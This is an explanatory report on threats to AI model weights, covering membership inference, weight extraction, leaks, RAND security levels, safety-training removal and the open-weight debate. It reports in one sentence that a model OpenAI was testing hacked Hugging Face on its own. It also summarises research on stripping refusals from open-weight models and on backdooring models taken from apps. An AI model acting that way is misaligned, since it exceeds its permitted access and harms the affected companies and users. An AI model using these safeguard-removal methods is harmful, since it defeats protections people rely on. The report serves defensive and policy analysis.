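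Language models are harder targets. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights. They used LiRA, which compares a text's loss in the target model with its loss in reference models, some trained on the text and some not. The comparison is necessary because predictable text has a low loss even in a model that was not trained on it.

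The attack's AUC stayed below 0.7 when models made one pass through the training data, as is common, and the amount of data was in the recommended proportion to the model's size. With much less data than recommended, one model reached 0.753 after one pass. Repetition also strengthened the attack. For one small model, two passes through half the data raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. An attacker would struggle to repeat this method on a leading commercial model, because training the reference models would cost too much.

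Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be training data, 713 were. Hayes and colleagues found that even the easiest of these 713 to extract would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An attacker can therefore infer that a model was trained on a text even when the model is unlikely to reproduce it.

Researchers disagree about how much access to the weights adds to query access. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) rates query attacks as nearly as effective as white-box ones, while *LeakBoost* (2026) describes white-box signals as typically stronger. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) agrees with *LeakBoost* and cites an attack that uses a language model's internal activations. The papers may differ partly because they make different assumptions about what a query attacker can see. If an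 API hides token probabilities, full access at least gives the attacker the exact loss, whether or not gradients and activations add anything more.

### What a threat model built from ATLAS would miss

ATLAS lists membership inference and model inversion as sub-techniques of Exfiltration via AI Inference API (T0024). MITRE rates both as Feasible, the lowest of its three levels. The definition of T0024 ties them to API access, and the entry on inversion describes using confidence scores from an API. The definition of T0044 does not mention recovering training data.

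LLM Data Leakage (T0057) comes closer to covering attacks on a private copy. It describes prompting a language model to reveal sensitive information, including proprietary training data, and does not require an API. It would cover extracting a book from an open-weight model, but not comparing weights before and after fine-tuning.

A company that followed only the links in T0044 would plan for manipulated inputs and could overlook privacy. If it started from T0024 instead, it would consider privacy but might rely on query limits, hidden probabilities and output filters, none of which affect an attacker running their own copy. It might also overlook that publishing a fine-tuned version of an open-weight model gives attackers both sets of weights that the method of Morris and colleagues requires. Attackers could also keep their copy and try again when better methods appear.

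### Defences that stay with the weights

A developer has to act before or during training to protect the training data from someone who later obtains the model. One step is to remove duplicates. Cooper and colleagues found that large models from Meta, Alibaba and Google had memorised the same famous passages from Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which many websites repeat. Finding duplicates in a huge dataset takes computing time, and a search for exact copies misses copies with small changes. Training for fewer passes over the data also helps, but may leave a model less accurate when the dataset is small.

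Removing sensitive records from the training data altogether is more reliable, because a model cannot memorise records it was not trained on. But the developer has to find the records first, and automatic filters miss some of them and also delete harmless text. Some models, such as those that predict illness from patient records, also need sensitive data to be useful.

Differentially private training keeps the records but limits the influence of each one. At every step, the developer caps the size of each record's gradient and adds random noise to the total. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible trained models, the training procedure M then satisfies

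Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a record was in the training data can become at most 73% sure. This limit applies to the weights themselves, so it holds however the attacker analyses them.

The noise makes the model less accurate, especially on rare cases, and capping each record's gradient separately takes extra memory and computing time. A larger ε reduces the loss of accuracy, but at an ε of 8 the same attacker could in principle become 99.97% sure. These limits describe the worst case, and Suri and colleagues note that they can overstate real leakage, which is one reason to also test models with actual attacks. The guarantee weakens when the same information appears in several records, so developers who use differential privacy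 still need to remove duplicates.

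## How attackers obtain weights, and what limits the harm

How much warning an owner gets, and whether the owner can cut off access, depends on how the attacker came to hold the weights.

| Route | Who gains access | Would the owner know? | Can the owner withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Anyone who downloads the files | Yes, though not who ends up with copies | Only by stopping new downloads from the official page |
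| Models inside apps and devices | Anyone who can unpack the software | Usually not | Only by leaving the model out of later versions |
| Exposed or deceptive storage | Whoever finds the store or runs the fake account | Perhaps, from access logs | By closing the store |
| Leak or theft | An insider, customer or intruder, and later perhaps everyone | Sometimes only when the weights appear online | By revoking accounts |

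Closing a route doesn't delete the copies people have already made.

A developer who publishes a model's weights chooses to give everyone full access. MITRE's entry on public AI artifacts (T0002) notes that some downloads require registration, and that owners who host the files themselves can get some information about who downloaded them. That information becomes much less useful once someone re-uploads the files elsewhere.

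### Models inside apps and devices

Companies put models on phones so that features respond quickly, work offline and don't send private photographs to a server. This also gives every user a copy of the model file.

In a January 2021 study (AML.CS0013), researchers searched the Google Play store for Android apps likely to contain deep learning models. They unpacked the apps with Apktool and extracted the models in compiled form, which MITRE still counts as full access. They then added a small network that detects a visual trigger, and a rule that overrides the original model's answer when the trigger appears. They built the detector using only a general set of images and several photographs of the trigger. The researchers identified 54 vulnerable apps, including apps for parental control, face authentication, financial services and cash recognition.

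Encryption makes extraction harder, but the app has to decrypt the model before running it. Researchers from the company Skyld showed this with Google Photos (AML.CS0058). They found some models unencrypted in the app's files, and captured others from the running app just after it decrypted them. The models included ones for face detection, object detection and depth estimation. MITRE says the models could enable white-box attacks, but doesn't record any by the researchers.

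### Exposed and deceptive storage

Trend Micro, a security company, found more than 8,000 private container registries exposed on the internet (AML.CS0028). A container registry stores packaged software that a company's servers download and run. The researchers downloaded over 20,000 packages, totalling several terabytes, without logging in. They found 1,453 different AI models inside, including models for checking identity documents and recognising faces.

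About 70% of the registries also let outsiders write to them. An attacker could have uploaded an altered model under the original's name, and the victim's automated systems might then have installed it. Trend Micro says the case is based on a real-world data poisoning attack, but MITRE classes it as an exercise and describes the tampering as something an adversary could do.

In another exercise (AML.CS0027), the owners themselves gave the attacker their models. According to MITRE, in August 2023 a security researcher known as threlfall_hax created accounts in the names of real organisations on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Employees mistook an account for their company's own, asked to join and uploaded private models. As the account's owner, the researcher could read and replace all of them. The researcher uploaded an altered copy of one model, containing remote-control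 software that would run when someone loaded it. Access controls on the company's own servers would not have prevented this, because the employees had chosen to share the files.

### Reading a model and replacing it

In both storage cases, the attacker could read the models and replace the copies other people used. In the Android study, the researchers could read and alter their own copies, but an attacker would still have needed to get the altered app onto victims' phones.

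The PoisonGPT exercise (AML.CS0019) shows how someone can try to bridge this gap without breaking into anything. Researchers downloaded the open-weight model GPT-J-6B and edited its weights so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The two versions' accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed by only 0.1%. The researchers uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face under the original's name with one letter missing. Hugging Face disabled the page after they told it about the exercise. The original model never changed, so only people who downloaded the imitation were at risk.

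Code signing helps protect against replacement of the model file. The developer signs the file with a private key, and software refuses to load it if the signature doesn't match. MITRE lists this as a mitigation for model manipulation. It doesn't stop someone from reading the weights, and it offers little protection to a user who trusts the wrong publisher.

MITRE tags at least four cases with T0044: the Android apps, Google Photos, the fake organisations and the container registries. It does not tag PoisonGPT or the Azure exercise in which Microsoft's red team stole a model. The PoisonGPT researchers had complete access to GPT-J-6B, but MITRE records only that they acquired a public model and changed it. Counting tagged cases is therefore a poor way to estimate how common full access is, especially through open-weight models.

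### Leaks and thefts

The best-known leak involved LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta offered the weights only to approved researchers, under a non-commercial licence, but about a week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies continued to circulate. In July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download, under a licence that allowed most commercial uses.

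Sharing weights with many people makes a leak much more likely. If each recipient independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995ⁿ for n recipients. That is about 5% for ten recipients and over 99% for a thousand. A model can leak even when few people have it. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked one of Mistral's models.

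Outsiders have also stolen weights. In October 2022, intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a service that generates stories and images, and people were soon sharing its image model online. A theft like this would support raising MITRE's maturity rating for T0044 from Demonstrated to Realized.

ATLAS also describes intrusions that could lead to stolen weights:

- In AML.CS0023, researchers found exposed clusters running Ray, software that spreads computing work over many machines. Anyone who could reach the interface for submitting jobs could run code. The researchers found cryptocurrency miners and signs of remote control on machines where several organisations ran production workloads. MITRE says intruders could have collected the models there, but does not record that they did.
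- In AML.CS0018, an attacker hides code in a notebook for Google Colab, an online programming service. If a victim runs the notebook and connects their Google Drive, the code can search for model files and copy them out.

A break-in at a model repository could expose many owners' weights at once. In July 2026 a model that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face on its own, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*. A breach like this is a reason to check who accessed private models, but it does not show that anyone took weights.

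Companies also use "theft" to describe distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. MITRE records that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax sent more than 16 million queries to Anthropic's Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (AML.CS0056). Distillation can copy a model's abilities, but it does not give the copier the original weights.

### How secure the weights need to be

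Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), identified 38 ways to attack a developer's weights. These include stolen passwords, software flaws, compromised suppliers, physical break-ins and bribing or coercing staff. The report defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should be able to stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Skilled professionals looking for easy targets.
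3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. Standard operations by the most capable hacking organisations, mostly state agencies.
5. Top-priority operations by the strongest of those organisations.

Nevo and colleagues judged that no developer could yet reach the fifth level, and that reaching it would require government help. They recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, letting fewer people handle them, and hardening the software staff use to access them.

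In its February 2025 safety framework, Google DeepMind used RAND's levels to set recommended protections for models with dangerous capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a stricter security standard, though the standard did not aim to stop the most sophisticated state attackers. One of its measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. An intruder could copy it out in about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second, but would need nearly 12 days at one megabyte per second, which gives the company much longer to notice.

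### Removing safety training

Someone who has the weights can change the model and run it without an API's logs and filters. The developer can't update that copy when somebody finds a new jailbreak.

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, usually without removing the knowledge it would need to answer them. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish reduced the model's refusal rate on harmful requests to about 1%, using one GPU and less than $200 of computing.

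Attackers can sometimes remove a model's refusals without fine-tuning. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models and found that refusal in each depended largely on one pattern in the model's internal activations. Editing the weights to suppress this pattern stopped most refusals and had little effect on other abilities.

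Researchers have tried to make safety training harder to remove, but their tests can make a defence look stronger than it is. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues re-examined two such defences and found that small changes to the fine-tuning attack could defeat them.

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested what a capable attacker might do with them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk threshold in both fields. It was slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models but did not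 substantially advance what was already available.

This is stronger evidence than a test of whether the released model refuses, because the researchers assumed attackers would remove the refusals. But it is still an estimate based on the methods and tools of 2025, and people who downloaded the weights can apply better methods to them later.

Another approach is to remove dangerous knowledge from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered out text about biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities, and filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

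The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore offers less protection when an attacker already has documents containing that information. Filtering may also be harder to apply to larger models, which can infer more from the remaining text, and to skills such as finding software flaws, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

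### The dispute over open weights

People who oppose publishing the weights of the most capable models point out that the developer can't withdraw them if someone later discovers a dangerous ability. A developer can correct a mistake much faster when the model is available only through an API.

Supporters of open weights point to the outside research that access to weights allows. Cooper and colleagues needed weights to measure exactly how much of a book a model had memorised, and the studies of how safety training can be removed also relied on them. Open weights also let a hospital keep patient records on its own computers, or let a company keep using a model after its developer has withdrawn it or raised the price.

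Open weights also benefit defenders. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI helped contain the Hugging Face attack while the United States was considering a ban on open weights. One incident can't show whether open weights help defenders more than attackers, but a ban would affect defenders too.

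Much of the disagreement is about added risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could do with existing models, websites and books. Withholding a model achieves little if a similar one is already public. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued for comparing a release with what is already available in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), and found that most studies of misuse had not done so properly.

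An early ATLAS case partly supports their argument. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model, because it feared misuse. Before OpenAI released it, two researchers at Brown University built a model with similar performance using public documentation, a similar public model and free cloud computing (AML.CS0007). Training a leading model now costs far more, so the case is weaker evidence about today's largest systems.

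Judging each release only against the previous one can miss a large total increase in dangerous capability, because each of ten releases may add only a small amount and look acceptable. A fixed threshold, such as whether a model gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, avoids this problem. But it requires tests that measure the danger well, and some developers may ignore the threshold.

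The US debate is also about where the models come from. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites researchers who say that China's embrace of open-weight models is narrowing the gap in AI capability between the two countries. Barring American companies from using Chinese models would reduce their dependence on Chinese developers but do little to stop a criminal from downloading the same weights.

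### What the ATLAS mitigations cover

MITRE maps two mitigations to T0044 that apply directly to these routes. One is access control for stored models and data (M0005), which includes limiting who can read the files, verifying people's identities before they join a model registry, and restricting who can write to the registry. It would have closed the registries that Trend Micro found. It is less effective against an authorised insider, and does not apply once the developer has published the weights.

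The other mitigation is to keep the model off users' devices (M0017). This would have prevented the extraction of the Android and Google Photos models. However, users then need a connection, wait longer for answers and send their data to a server. The mitigation also works less well if other parts of the system that are useful to an attacker remain on the device. Kaspersky's antivirus product, for example, extracted features from files on the user's computer and sent them to a model in the cloud (AML.CS0014). Researchers studied the local software, trained a proxy model and evaded the real detector with most of their altered malware files.

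MITRE also recommends encrypting AI artifacts (M0012), which it maps to the collection of models and the theft of intellectual property, but not to T0044. Encryption helps when an intruder copies a file without the key, but not when the intruder can read the model from a running system, as the Google Photos researchers did.

### Defences after an attacker has a copy

Both mitigations mapped to T0044 have to work before an attacker gets the weights. After that, the owner can still make the running system harder to fool. Adversarial training does this by using attacks as training examples. The developer chooses the weights θ that minimise the average, over the training data, of

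max L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

Developers cannot compute the exact maximum for a large network, so they approximate it, often with projected gradient descent. The method assumes that the attacker knows the weights. In 2018 Madry and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their network classified about 87% of unaltered images correctly, and about 46% when a white-box attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. An ordinary network scored about 95% on unaltered images and 4% under attack. By 2024 the best methods had exceeded 70% under attack. These figures apply only to the kind of change the researchers tested, so an attacker may do better by rotating the image or adding a visible patch.

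To counter attacks built with full access, MITRE also recommends that the owner detect adversarial inputs (M0015), clean inputs before the model processes them (M0010) and combine several different models (M0006). These measures work best when the attacker has only some of the components. Someone who stole the model but not the filter must guess how the filter works, or test it through the live service, where the owner can monitor the attempts. If the filter is an open-weight model, the attacker can download it and build an input that gets past both the filter and the model.

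An owner who discovers a theft can retrain the model or replace it with a different one. Attacks built on the stolen copy may still work against the new model, particularly if it was trained on similar data, so the owner needs to test it against them. The thief can still use the stolen copy for other purposes, such as generating harmful text or searching for private training data.
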